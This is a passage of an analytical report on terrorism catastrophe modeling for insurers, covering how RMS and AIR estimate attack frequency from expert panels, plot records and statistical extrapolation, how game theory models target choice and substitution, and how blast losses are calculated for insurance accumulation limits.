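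The model's average of 450 deaths a year is equivalent to an attack as deadly as September 11 every six or seven years, and it counts only employees. The estimate assumes that attacks happen on weekday afternoons, when most buildings are fullest, and it includes nuclear and biological attacks that could kill far more people than died in 2001. As with hurricanes, a few years without a major attack could not show that the average was wrong.

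### AIR's panel

AIR released its terrorism model a year after the attacks. The model relied on a standing panel of five people, including a former FBI executive, a former deputy assistant secretary of energy, and a former official of the CIA and the Defense Department (Churney 2006, *Perspectives on Terrorism Modelling*, a presentation for AIR).

According to Risk.net's *Boston-based AIR releases terrorism risk model*, AIR combined its experts' opinions using the Delphi method, which RAND developed at the start of the Cold War. In a typical Delphi exercise, each expert answers alone, sees the others' answers without their names, and may then revise. Anonymity is meant to keep the group from deferring to its most senior or most confident member. Jack Seaquist, who managed the model, told Insurance Journal in *New AIR Estimation Model Helps Insurers Price Terrorism Risk* (2003) that the experts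 supplied both the frequency of attacks and, "more importantly, the distribution of them."

Seaquist's slides *AIR Terrorism Loss Estimation Model* (2002) show how the panel's answers became event rates. For each terrorist group, the experts estimated how often it would attack and how its attacks would divide among target types, weapon types and places, given its aims, resources and history and the security it faced. Suppose they expected one group to attack once in 20 years and to choose a truck bomb against a New York office building 20% of the time. That group contributes 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 attacks of this kind a year. A second group that attacks once in five years but makes that choice only 2% of the time adds 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004, for a total of 0.014, or one such attack in about 70 years. AIR then spread this rate over individual buildings. By 2006 its catalogue contained 500,000 simulated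 years.

Estimating the frequency of attacks separately for each group makes the experts' reasoning easier to inspect than a single national estimate would, but it doesn't give them any more evidence about how often each group will attack. Five people with careers in the same few agencies may share mistaken assumptions, and anonymous feedback cannot correct a mistake that everyone shares. RMS's 2006 hurricane elicitation had a similar weakness, but critics could at least compare its estimate with a century of storms.

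In 2011, AIR lowered its estimates of how often attacks will happen because its experts thought Al Qaeda was less able to carry out large coordinated attacks in the United States (Claims Journal, 2011). It raised them in 2016, after the rise of the Islamic State, according to Chia (2016), a consultant at the firm. AIR's parent company, Verisk, still offers the model under the Verisk name.

Seaquist (2011), in *Assessing Terrorism Risk Ten Years After 9/11*, cited 32 terrorism cases against the US homeland since 2001 as evidence that the panel's judgments were good. About 60% involved explosives and 30% small arms, and he wrote that the panel's relative frequencies for weapons, targets and places agreed well with experience. This supports the distribution of attacks, which matters for price differences between buyers, but it does not test the number of attacks per year. The support for the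 distribution is also partial, because the 2016 model left out shootings, which made up nearly a third of the cases, on the grounds that they rarely do much damage to property.

### Counting plots instead of losses

By its tenth anniversary report, *Terrorism Risk in the Post-9/11 Era* (2011), RMS was describing expert opinion as something to minimize. The report calculates attack frequency from three inputs: the number of attacks planned each year, the share that the authorities fail to stop, and a factor for the security crackdown that follows a successful attack.

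RMS counts planned attacks mainly from court records. It includes a plot if a court convicted the plotters of terrorism, and excludes it if the court acquitted them of everything. If they were convicted only of a lesser charge, such as an immigration offense, RMS includes the plot when the trial revealed reasonable grounds to believe the plot was real. It generally leaves out cases with no arrests. The method suits a firm without access to classified information, and outsiders can check it. Its main drawback is delay, because a plot enters the count only after the case reaches court.

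RMS put the average for the United States at four planned "macro attacks" a year, with a practical ceiling of about ten. It defined these as attacks capable of causing more than $1 billion in economic losses, more than 100 deaths or 500 injuries, or "massively symbolic damage." Elsewhere in the report, it defined a macro attack as one at least as severe as a car bomb. The difference matters to an insurer because most car bombs cause far less than $1 billion in losses.

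The second input, the chance of escaping detection, depends on the number of plotters. RMS reasons that each additional plotter brings more phone calls, relatives and acquaintances, any of which could lead the police to the plot. RMS has not published its formula, but a simple one illustrates the effect. If each plotter independently has a 15% chance of exposing the plot, the chance that *n* plotters escape detection is 0.85ⁿ, which is 85% for one person, 72% for two, 20% for ten and 5% for the 19 hijackers of September 11. RMS cites an instruction from Osama bin Laden that plots against the United States should involve no more than ten people, which suggests that he also thought larger plots were more likely to be detected.

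If large attacks need many people, then by this argument the most expensive attacks are the least likely to succeed. But the size of a team is only loosely related to the size of the loss. RMS reports that the largest of almost 2,000 vehicle bombs worldwide since 2001 was about the size of the 1995 Oklahoma City bomb, which two men built. AIR put the insured loss in Oklahoma City at only $145 million, so even a bomb of that size need not be a catastrophe for insurers, and the loss depends heavily on where it explodes.

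RMS assumed that 80% to 90% of all plots fail, a range it took from past terrorist campaigns. It found support in the confession of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks. He claimed 7 successful attacks and 32 unsuccessful ones, a failure rate of 82%.

Court records cannot include plots that nobody discovered. *Terror Queues*, a paper in *Operations Research*, proposes a way to estimate their number. It treats plots as customers waiting in a line and undercover agents as the staff who serve them. If agents spend nearly all their time on plots they have already found, they are probably missing others, so data on how busy they are can indicate how many plots remain undetected. Such data would normally be secret, so the method is of limited use to insurers.

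Undercover work creates the opposite problem. Seaquist noted that informants' tips and police stings had caught many domestic plotters, and some of those plots might never have become dangerous on their own. Removing those plots from the data would lower both the number of planned attacks and the share that the authorities stopped, leaving the number that got through unchanged. An error in the plot count therefore matters less if the failure rate is calculated from the same cases than if it comes partly from campaigns elsewhere, as in RMS's 2011 calculation.

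### RMS's case for narrow bounds

RMS's calculation assumes four planned attacks a year and a failure rate of 80% to 90%, which implies 0.4 to 0.8 successful attacks a year, or four to eight in a decade. By RMS's own account, the United States had none in the decade after September 11. If attacks occurred independently, the chance of none in ten years would be 1.8% at the lower rate and 0.03% at the higher. RMS called its figure of four a conservative estimate and defended it by arguing that attempts were likely to continue. The crackdown factor explains little of the discrepancy, since it reduces the rate only after an attack succeeds. The crackdown that followed September 11 may have lasted all decade, but in that case the failure rate should already reflect it.

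The crackdown factor is central to a broader argument RMS had been making since the model's early years. In *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA*, a paper submitted to Congress, Woo (2005) pointed out that a government can do a great deal to prevent a second attack after the first, whereas it cannot prevent a second hurricane. Woo, who developed RMS's approach to terrorism, concluded that there was only an "exceedingly slight chance" of three or more separate major attacks in a year. RMS's *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk*, a white paper written before Congress debated the program's 2014 expiry, went further and described the annual frequency as "quite narrowly bounded." In this view, terrorism insurance covers losses that occur when counterterrorism fails, much as flood insurance covers losses that occur when a levee fails.

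This argument confuses how much the number of attacks varies from year to year with how well anyone knows the average. A crackdown could reduce the yearly variation without making the average any better known. Even the effect on yearly variation is hardly noticeable at the low rates that matter for catastrophic losses. If major attacks occurred independently once in 50 years on average, the chance of three or more in one year would already be only about one in 750,000. The average is very sensitive to the failure rate, because twice as many plots get through if the authorities stop 80% of them instead of 90%. RMS's own range for the failure rate therefore leaves the average uncertain by a factor of two. The failure rate is also common to every plot, so a new way of hiding communications could raise the chance of success for all of them.

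Two cases on RMS's own list suggest that a crackdown does not quickly close every gap in security. Richard Reid boarded a plane with a bomb in his shoe in December 2001, three months after September 11. A second team of bombers reached London's transport network on 21 July 2005, two weeks after the bombings there that killed 52 people. Nobody stopped either plot in advance, and both failed because the bombs did not work.

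In 2014 RMS lowered its estimates of the frequency of large attacks in Canada, Denmark, Ireland, Italy and the United Kingdom after reviewing a decade of data on attacks and plots. It said it kept several risk outlooks in the model because the level of risk could change quickly. Keeping several outlooks is sensible, but it is somewhat at odds with the claim that counterterrorism holds the frequency of attacks within narrow bounds.

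### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

A purely statistical approach does not require estimating anyone's intentions. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) estimated how likely an attack as deadly as September 11 was, given the sizes of all the other attacks on record. They used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007 and measured size by the number of deaths. Their threshold was 2,749 deaths, the database's figure for the attacks in New York. They removed that event before fitting any model. The largest remaining attack was a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500 people.

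The sizes of attacks follow what statisticians call a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are rare but much more common than a bell curve would allow. One such distribution is the power law. If it holds for attacks with at least *m* deaths, the share of those that kill at least *x* is

(*x*/*m*)^−(α − 1).

Clauset and Woodard set *m* at 10 and estimated α at 2.4. With these values, each tenfold increase in deaths makes attacks about 25 times rarer. Of attacks that kill at least 10 people, about 1 in 2,600 would kill 2,749 or more. In a thousand such attacks, the chance of at least one on the scale of September 11 is about 32%.

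To measure the uncertainty, they used a method called the bootstrap. They drew 10,000 new samples at random from the recorded attacks, fitted the distribution again to each, and saw how much the answer varied. They also tried other heavy-tailed distributions, because statistical tests could not tell which was correct:

| Distribution fitted to the largest attacks | Chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 11, worldwide, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
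|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting at 10 deaths | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Power law, starting point estimated from the data | 35% | 18% to 67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12% to 27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6% to 17% |

Clauset and Woodard summarized the chance of such an attack as 11% to 35%, so the attack was not a statistical outlier. Spread evenly over 40 years, that is an annual rate between about 1 in 340 and 1 in 94. Using the lowest and highest ends of the intervals widens the range to between 1 in 600 and 1 in 36. Even this is much narrower than the range of 1 in 1,200 to 1 in 5 estimated from a single attack in thirty years. The thousands of smaller attacks therefore add a lot of information, provided that large attacks follow the same pattern as small ones.

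Some statisticians doubted that the intervals were wide enough. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. A 90% interval should contain the true value in 90% of trials. The method's intervals came close to that or did better in four of the six tests, but in the other two they contained the true value only 64% and 71% of the time. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, replied to their critics that the power law deserved some priority because researchers had proposed mechanisms that would produce it, and that more flexible distributions risked fitting noise. They agreed that there is no clear statistical way to choose between distributions that fit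 the data but give conflicting answers.

This result is also hard for insurers to use because the estimate covers the whole world, and Clauset and Woodard warned that it was unclear whether anyone could make accurate estimates for individual countries. The estimate counts only deaths, while insurers also pay for buildings and lost income. The Sinjar bombing, the deadliest remaining attack in the data, would have cost American property insurers almost nothing.

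The forecast also depends on the total number of future attacks. The yearly number of deadly attacks in the database rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, mostly because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Clauset and Woodard therefore made three forecasts for 2012 to 2021. The chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 11 was 4% to 12% with 400 attacks a year, 19% to 46% with 2,000, and 64% to 94% with 10,000. Choosing among these forecasts requires a judgment about future wars, which the statistical method had seemed to make unnecessary.

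### What 25 quiet years can show

Since September 2001, no terrorist attack has caused US insurers a major loss. If such attacks occur independently at a constant annual rate *r*, the chance of none in 25 years is e^(−25*r*):

| Average frequency of a major loss | Chance of 25 years without one |
|---|---|
| Once in 5 years | 0.7% |
| Once in 10 years | 8% |
| Once in 25 years | 37% |
| Once in 50 years | 61% |
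| Once in 100 years | 78% |
| Once in 200 years | 88% |

The quiet period is strong evidence against a rate of one major loss every five years, but it hardly helps an insurer choose between one in 50 years and one in 100. Someone who thought those two rates equally likely in 2001 should now give the lower rate a probability of about 56%. The quiet would have to last about 300 years for the record to favor the lower rate by 20 to 1, and no one expects the threat to stay constant for that long. Yet the expected loss is twice as large at the higher rate. For an attack that costs $40 billion, it is $800 million a year instead of $400 million.

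RMS addressed this problem by using near misses. Its white paper uses a counterfactual analysis to estimate how many plots from the decade after September 11 could have succeeded with different luck. The estimate accounts for each plot's chance of escaping detection, given the number of plotters, and the chance that the weapon would have failed anyway. RMS says the resulting frequency "aligns closely" with the one in its model.

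The approach has merit because plots are much more numerous than losses. RMS counted 30 major US plots in that decade that ended in terrorism convictions. If plots occur at random, 30 in ten years gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.0 to 4.3 a year, which is narrow for this subject. Only three major US plotters evaded the authorities before the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013. Three in a decade gives a much wider interval, from about one every 16 years to nearly one a year.

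The method deserves better evidence than the agreement RMS reports. RMS gives neither the counterfactual frequency nor the modeled one in the paper, so readers cannot judge how closely they match. The comparison was also not independent, because RMS had already used plot data to set the model's inputs. RMS also sold the model, and it wrote the paper to persuade policymakers that such models could guide their decision on the federal program. The result may still be right, but an insurer would want to see the list of plots, the probability assigned to each, and a test on later plots that were not used to build the model.

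Even a perfect count of plots would not be enough to estimate how often major insured losses will occur, because that also depends on the share of successful attacks that cause one. Suppose one attack every five years would get through and work as planned. If 10% of those attacks caused a major insured loss, such losses would occur once in 50 years, and if 5% did, once in 100 years. Modelers cannot estimate that share from plots that the police stopped, because those plots caused no losses. RMS described the plots as relatively low in lethality and many of the plotters as amateurs, which suggests that the share is small, but this description is not precise enough to tell 5% from 10%.

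## Modeling an attacker who chooses the target

Storm shutters do not affect a hurricane's path. If they halve the damage to a house, a catastrophe model can halve the loss from each storm and leave the storms' annual rates unchanged. Barriers around an office tower can reduce both the damage from an attack and the chance of one, because attackers who notice them may choose another target. The chance of an attack on some other building then rises, even though nothing about that building has changed.

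John Major, an actuary at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, said in Insurance Journal's *New Report Addresses Challenge of Modeling Terrorism Risk* (2002) that storms "will not change course after you build a seawall." Woo writes in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* that faults and coastlines fix where natural disasters happen, whereas terrorists can travel. To estimate *q*, the chance that a given attack hits a particular building, modelers had to account for how well each building is protected. They turned to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides.

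### Major's model

Major (2002), in *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk*, proposed borrowing methods that military analysts had developed in wartime. In his model, a defender divides limited protection among the possible targets, and an attacker chooses a target and how much effort to put into attacking it. The attacker tries to maximize the expected damage, which is the chance that the attack succeeds times the value of the target, and the defender tries to minimize it. Both put the same value on each target, so whatever one side gains the other loses.

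The attacker in this model knows how much difference extra protection would make at each target but cannot see where the defender has put it. Each side does worse if the other can predict what it will do. If the attacker always attacked the most valuable target, the defender would protect only that one, and the attacker would do better elsewhere. In the solution, neither side can do better by changing only its own plan. The defender spreads protection so that every target worth attacking offers the same expected damage. The attacker chooses among those targets at random, with odds that give the defender no reason to move any protection.

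A small example shows how this works. It is simpler than Major's model because it leaves out the attacker's effort. Suppose there are two buildings, worth 100 and 60, and an attack on a building with *D* units of protection succeeds with probability e^(−*D*). The defender has one unit to divide. The best division puts 0.76 on the more valuable building and 0.24 on the other, so attacks on them succeed 47% and 78% of the time, respectively. The expected damage is 47 in both cases, and the attacker chooses each building half the time.

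An insurer can turn this into a distribution of losses. When someone attempts an attack, there is a 23% chance of losing 100, a 39% chance of losing 60, and a 37% chance of losing nothing. The larger building is worth two-thirds more than the smaller one, but both have the same expected loss because the larger one is better protected. An insurer that set premiums by value alone would overcharge the larger building's owner. This result depends on the defender having divided the protection well, which would be difficult for thousands of separate owners and several levels of government.

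The distribution applies only once someone attempts an attack. Kardes and Hall (2005) point out in *Survey of Literature on Strategic Decision Making in the Presence of Adversaries* that Major's model covers the severity of losses but not their frequency, so an insurer still needs an attack rate from another source. Major called the model highly simplified and said that access to terrorism expertise was crucial.

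Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, questioned two of his assumptions. The first is that attackers and defenders value targets equally. Attackers may also care about publicity and how hard an attack is to carry out, so the Statue of Liberty could attract them far more than the cost of its destruction would suggest. A building's insured value may therefore be a poor guide to its appeal. The second is that attackers know how effective extra protection would be but not which protection is in place. Bier found this odd, because defenders themselves often don't know how effective extra protection would be. Evidence found in July 2004 supports her on the second assumption. According to Woo, a computer engineer in Pakistan had files of Al Qaeda surveillance on financial buildings in New York and Washington, with notes on how security varied by place and time.

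### How RMS ranked cities, targets and weapons

RMS advertised its 2002 model as based on game theory. Woo said the probabilistic approach used for natural catastrophes was "simply not up to the challenge," according to Insurance Journal's *RMS Unveils Game Theory-Based Terrorism Risk Model* (2002).

His published method begins with experts, who sort American cities into tiers and target types into classes according to their attractiveness to Al Qaeda. They consider symbolic value, name recognition in the Middle East, and the likely economic and human losses. Woo then assumes that each step down the ranking divides attractiveness by a constant factor. For a target of class *T* in a city of tier *C*, the attractiveness *U* is given by

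log *U* = *k*₀ − *k*₁*C* − *k*₂*T*.

The next step uses a result from the game. If the attacker randomizes so that the defender cannot gain by moving protection, the probability of choosing a target is proportional to 1/(*U* × *s*), where *s* is the amount by which a little more protection would reduce the attack's chance of success. Woo assumes that *s* is smaller at more attractive targets, because defenders have already protected them heavily, and he makes it proportional to *U*^(−*g*) for some positive number *g*. The probability of choosing a target is then proportional to *U*^(*g* − 1), which gives

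log *P* = *a* − *b*₁*C* − *b*₂*T*.

If *g* is 1, the attacker is equally likely to choose any target, as in the example of the two buildings. If *g* is between 1 and 2, more attractive targets are more likely to be attacked, but less than in proportion to their attractiveness. Woo describes the effect of game theory as shifting attacks away from the most attractive targets, which happens only if *g* is less than 2. He gives no value for *g* and instead proposes estimating *b*₁ and *b*₂ from data, with expert judgment where data are sparse.

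Game theory therefore determines the equation's form, while the experts largely decide how steeply the probabilities fall. Woo compares the equation to the Gutenberg-Richter law, which relates the number of earthquakes to their magnitude. The comparison makes the terrorism equation seem better supported than it is. Seismologists found their law in records of many earthquakes, whereas Woo derived his equation from assumptions about how rankings relate to attractiveness and how quickly extra protection loses its effect.

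By 2007 the model covered more than 3,000 individual targets. LaTourrette and Willis describe eight tiers of cities, with an 89% chance that any attack would be in one of the ten highest-ranked. RMS divided 35 types of target into eight groups by likelihood of attack. Government buildings were in the first group, skyscrapers, stock exchanges, hotels and airports in the second, shopping malls and restaurants in the fourth, and power plants and dams in the last.

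RMS also assigned relative likelihoods to 37 methods of attack, from a 600-pound bomb to a five-kiloton nuclear weapon. These depended partly on each method's "logistics burden," a measure of the skill, labor, time and money it required, with heavier burdens making a method less likely. Complex weapons also need more plotters, which makes discovery more likely, and Woo thought a nuclear device would involve dozens of operatives. The likelihoods varied by several orders of magnitude, which LaTourrette and Willis considered broadly consistent with the historical record.

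The model multiplies these likelihoods by the overall attack frequency to get an annual rate for each event in its catalogue. Suppose there are 0.09 successful attacks a year nationwide, 30% of them in one city, 20% of those against skyscrapers, and 5% of those with a two-ton truck bomb. The rate of such bombings in that city is 0.09 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.00027 a year, or about one every 3,700 years. If the city has 50 skyscrapers and the model treats them alike, each has a rate of about one every 185,000 years. A skyscraper in an otherwise identical city that was a tenth as likely to be attacked would have a tenth of that rate, however uncertain the national frequency was.

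The concentration of attacks in a few cities also makes it harder for an insurer to diversify. According to slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2013), commercial insurers cannot build a large business without covering many properties in the main city centers, where demand for terrorism insurance is also strongest. An insurer that charged one national price would attract mainly buyers in those cities, and its average claim would be higher than the national average.

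The model was much less able to distinguish between buildings of the same type. Users could raise the likelihood for an unusually iconic building or lower it for a very secure one, such as the White House. In practice, nearly all targets of a given type had the same settings because nobody had the information to set them individually. Installing barriers would therefore not normally have changed the modeled chance of an attack on a building.

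RMS accounted for attackers' adaptation mostly by revising whole categories of targets when experts judged that real attackers had changed their behavior. In PropertyCasualty360's *Evolving Terror Threats Added To RMS Risk Model* (2003), Woo said the firm had changed its target priorities because terrorists were turning from well-protected government and military sites toward commercial sites and infrastructure such as bridges, rail stations and gas stations.

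### Target substitution

Target substitution occurs when an attacker switches to another target or method because the first is better protected. Suppose an attacker can see how well two buildings are protected and chooses the one where the expected damage is higher. Building A is worth 100 and building B is worth 60.

| | Expected damage at A | Expected damage at B | Attacker chooses | Expected loss |
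|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before A adds protection | 100 × 50% = 50 | 60 × 60% = 36 | A | 50 |
| After A adds protection | 100 × 20% = 20 | 60 × 60% = 36 | B | 36 |

If the attacker had stayed with A, the protection would have reduced the expected loss to 20. Because the attacker moves to B, the expected loss falls only to 36, and more than half of the apparent benefit disappears. Much of the protection is also unnecessary, because once A's success rate falls below 36%, the attacker prefers B and further spending at A does not reduce the total loss.

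The effect on an insurer depends on which buildings it covers. If it covers only A, its expected loss per attempted attack falls from 50 to zero. If it covers only B, its expected loss rises from zero to 36, although its customer has done nothing. If it covers both, its expected loss falls from 50 to 36.

Protection can even raise the total expected insured loss if attackers and insurers value buildings differently. Suppose B is still worth 60 to the attacker but its destruction would cost insurers 90. The attacker makes the same choices as before, but the expected insured loss after A adds protection is 90 × 60% = 54, compared with 50 at the start. Bier shows more generally that a defender can make one target so secure that too much risk shifts to others. In her model, the defender does not know exactly what the attacker wants, so adding protection at one target gradually raises the probability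 of an attack on the other without making it certain.

Woo's best example of substitution comes from Istanbul. After the 1998 bombings of its embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, the US government spent several hundred million dollars protecting its embassies and moved some to safer sites. In November 2003, terrorists bombed the British consulate and the local headquarters of the bank HSBC in Istanbul. Woo writes that they had also scouted the US embassy there but did not plan an attack on it because of its security. This is good evidence because the attackers are known to have considered the better-protected target. Woo also cites the 2004 bombing of commuter trains in Madrid, which is weaker evidence. Trains are easier to attack than government buildings, but that does not show that the bombers would have chosen a government building if it had been less secure.

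Substitution can raise or lower insured losses. In 2003 Woo expected attackers to move from government sites toward commercial ones, which would be bad for commercial insurers. By 2005 he expected better security at commercial buildings to push attacks toward public transport and so reduce insured losses. The London transport bombings of July 2005 fit that expectation, and RMS's *Fifteen Years After 7/7* (2020) describes them as an important opportunity to validate its model. But one attack on a subway is weak evidence for substitution, because a model with fixed probabilities could also have included subway attacks.

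The argument also requires attackers to compare their options. Woo's standard of rationality requires only that attackers act on consistent preferences, which can include martyrdom and need not make sense to anyone else. Some attackers may still stick to one target for personal reasons. Shan and Zhuang (2013) model both strategic attackers, who respond to protection, and non-strategic ones, who do not. If half of all attackers would choose building A whatever its protection, the expected loss after A improves its security is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 36 = 28. This is lower than the 36 expected if all attackers were strategic, but higher than a model without substitution would predict.

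### The dispute over fixed probabilities

Engineers developed probabilistic risk analysis to assess the safety of nuclear reactors. It breaks an accident into steps and gives each step a probability. After 2001, US agencies applied similar methods to terrorism, and several academics objected that terrorist attacks do not happen at random, as pump and valve failures do. These academics were mainly concerned with how governments should spend money on defense. Insurers use much of the same arithmetic, but usually to estimate how much they should expect to lose if protection stays as it is.

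*Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (Cox, 2008) criticized multiplying the probability of an attack by its chance of success and the resulting loss, partly because these quantities are correlated. Suppose two buildings are each worth 100. An attack would succeed 80% of the time at one and 20% at the other, but the insurer doesn't know which is which. It gives each building a 50% chance of being the target and an average success rate of 50%, so it calculates a total expected loss of 50. If the attacker finds out which building is weaker and always chooses it, the expected loss is actually 80.

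This objection affects the price level, since the insurer in the example would collect premiums worth less than two-thirds of its expected claims. A model can avoid the error if its success rate describes the targets attackers would choose rather than an average one. RMS's experts estimated the chance that an attempted attack would succeed, and they may have allowed for attackers' ability to find weak targets. Multiplying the numbers is sound if they did, but if they had an average building in mind, the model's losses are too low and the calculation would not reveal the mistake.

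Cox also argued that scores from the formula cannot show how best to divide money among defenses. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, made a related criticism in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008). The department's assessment used an event tree, in which each branch represents one way an attack could proceed, and assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions much as an engineer would to equipment failures. The council wanted a model in which terrorists choose the action that best serves their aims. It advised the department not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the problems.

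*Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell et al., 2010) argues that no single method is likely to be enough, but that event trees can still help analysts break an attack into parts. A probability for a terrorist's decision expresses the analyst's uncertainty about it, and analysts can get that probability from experts or from a model of the terrorist's choices. On this view, game theory can supply probabilities for the event tree instead of replacing it.

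Paté-Cornell and Guikema's *Probabilistic Modeling of Terrorist Threats* (2002) had already shown how to combine the two approaches. They modeled terrorists' decisions and used the results as inputs to a model of US decisions. They also proposed repeating the process in steps, with each side updating its beliefs and plans. Their example used fictitious numbers, though, and Kardes and Hall note that they did not put the repeated version into practice. The reply from Ezell and colleagues is persuasive on method, but analysts still have to find out what terrorists want and know.

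Fixed probabilities cause errors in a slightly different version of the example of buildings A and B. Suppose the insurer is unsure of the attacker's preferences and thinks there is a 70% chance of an attack on A and a 30% chance of one on B. After A adds protection, the correct probabilities become 20% and 80%.

| | Expected loss at A | Expected loss at B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before A adds protection | 35.0 | 10.8 | 45.8 |
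| After, if the odds stay at 70:30 | 14.0 | 10.8 | 24.8 |
| After, with the correct odds | 4.0 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

An insurer setting prices before the change needs only the top row, because it can calculate the right premium without knowing how the attacker would respond to new barriers. A government deciding whether to pay for the barriers needs to compare the top row with the bottom one. If it keeps using the old odds, it will expect a benefit of 21 and get only 13. The criticism of fixed probabilities therefore matters more for decisions about defense than for ordinary insurance pricing.

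Insurers would run into this problem if they rewarded security with lower premiums. With fixed odds, the expected loss at A falls by 60%, so an insurer might offer a 60% discount on the part of the premium that covers it. The correct reduction is 89%, so A's discount is too small, while B's premium is far too low. Fixed odds also overstate the barriers' benefit to the country as a whole. AIG was objecting to the same weakness when it complained that AIR's model was static.

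Woo set out his position before most of this criticism appeared, and he too held that terrorists do not behave like storms. He argued that insurers do not need to predict the next attack. Seismologists cannot say when the next large earthquake will strike California, but they can estimate the probability of a loss to a group of properties there. RMS repeated the point in 2013, when it argued for modeling terrorism at a strategic rather than a tactical level, according to PropertyCasualty360's *RMS* (2013).

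This is a good answer for an insurer that covers properties across the country, which can tolerate some mistakes about which building attackers will choose, but it is less helpful to one with many policies around a single landmark. Frequent updates also help, since commercial policies usually last a year and RMS revised its probabilities twice a year, but only if the experts notice a change in attackers' behavior before it causes a large loss.

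Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, pointed out that attackers can research their options before acting, so they may know things that the defender's experts do not. Even unbiased experts can then mislead a defender, because an attack they consider unlikely may be the one that attackers have found to be easy. If the defender leaves that target unprotected because of the low estimate, the attack becomes even easier.

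Insurers do not face that last difficulty when they choose which policies to sell, because terrorists have no reason to care which company insures a building. An insurer that takes on more property in a city with a low modeled risk does not make the city a better target. To set an average premium, insurers also need the experts' probabilities to be right only on average, even if attackers know more about each case. The United States has had too few attacks for insurers to check whether the probabilities meet that standard. Attackers' private information is therefore a reason for insurers to add a larger loading and to limit their accumulation around any one target, including those the model ranks as unlikely.

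## Calculating the loss from a given attack

An attacker chooses where a bomb goes off, but the blast spreads the same way whatever the motive. Engineers can study blasts from weapons tests, industrial accidents and bombings in other countries, so having few attacks on US soil is much less of a problem for calculating losses than for estimating frequency. Insurers trusted the loss calculation more than any other part of the terrorism models, and they found uses for it that don't require knowing how likely an attack is.

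### From the attack to the insured loss

The calculation follows the same steps as a hurricane model, starting with the type of attack, which determines the area affected. Blast pressure from a bomb falls quickly with distance, although nearby buildings can shield some places and reflect the blast onto others. A chemical, biological or radiological release spreads with the wind, so the same attack could affect different neighborhoods on different days.

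The model then estimates the share of each building's value that the attack would destroy, which depends on the building's construction. A reinforced-concrete frame may survive a blast that would bring down a brick building of the same size. Contamination can leave a building structurally sound but unusable until someone cleans it. To estimate deaths and injuries, the model combines the damage with the number of people inside, which varies with the building's use and the time of day. Finally, it applies the deductibles, limits and exclusions in each policy.

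The US Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), a form that large insurers must complete, contains a simplified version of this calculation. It describes an explosion above a cluster of data centers in Ashburn, Virginia. Insurers must assume that the blast destroys all property within 100 meters, half of it between 100 and 300 meters away, and a quarter of it between 300 and 500 meters away. (The form also specifies losses from fire, which the example below leaves out.) These zones ignore differences in construction, which commercial models take into account. For an invented insurer with $1.2 billion of property in the area, the loss would be:

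| Distance from the explosion | Insured value | Share destroyed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 100 meters | $200 million | 100% | $200 million |
| 100 to 300 meters | $400 million | 50% | $200 million |
| 300 to 500 meters | $600 million | 25% | $150 million |
| Total | $1,200 million | | $550 million |

The edge of the damaged area can matter more than the center, because the outer zones cover much more ground. If property were spread evenly across the area, the innermost circle would contain 4% of it and account for only a ninth of the loss. Moving the outer boundary from 500 to 600 meters would raise the total loss by about 31%, so even for a conventional bomb, a modest error in how far the damage extends can change the result considerably.

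For workers' compensation, insurers filling out the form must assume that 40% of the workers in the area die, 5% are permanently and totally disabled, 20% have a permanent partial disability, and 35% have a temporary one. An insurer covering 1,000 workers there would face 400 death claims and 600 injury claims.

### Losses the models leave out

Terrorism models generally leave out liability, meaning the cost of lawsuits against building owners, security firms and others whom victims might blame. The *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (Federal Insurance Office, US Treasury, 2026) explains that insurers cannot easily project what claims people would bring over an attack that a third party committed. The Treasury has asked insurers to project these claims only once, in 2020.

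Liability is hard to estimate even after an attack. Kunreuther and Pauly cite an early breakdown of the September 11 losses that put liability other than aviation at $10 billion, about 31% of the losses listed. A later estimate by the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, put liability at 12% of the total. Lawsuits can also last for years. According to GAO, insurers were still in court in November 2005 over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing.

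The models also omit government property and most indirect economic losses, such as a fall in tourism after an attack. These omissions hardly affect a private insurer, which pays only for what its policies cover. They matter more to a government deciding how much to spend on security, because the modeled loss will be smaller than the harm to the country.

### Limiting what one attack can cost

An insurer can use severity estimates to limit how much it insures in one place. It draws a circle around a likely target, adds up the property and workers it covers inside it, and calculates what an attack there would cost. It then compares the result with the most it is willing to lose in one event. If the invented insurer in the table set that limit at $500 million, its modeled loss would be $50 million too high. To meet the limit, it could give up $50 million of cover in the innermost zone, $100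 million in the middle zone or $200 million in the outer one.

The insurer can calculate this loss without knowing how likely the attack is. It can choose which targets to check, or avoid that judgment by moving the circle across the whole city to find where its loss would be largest. The method requires accurate addresses. Two group life insurers told GAO in 2008 that they had begun using models to review catastrophic scenarios, but that some employers had not told them where their employees worked.

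Insurers applied such limits. Property insurers told GAO that they might restrict cover in places such as New York City. Some smaller workers' compensation insurers turned away employers with many workers in densely populated areas. The US Treasury now asks large insurers to list the zip codes where they cover the most payroll and the most property, along with their largest probable loss at a single location.

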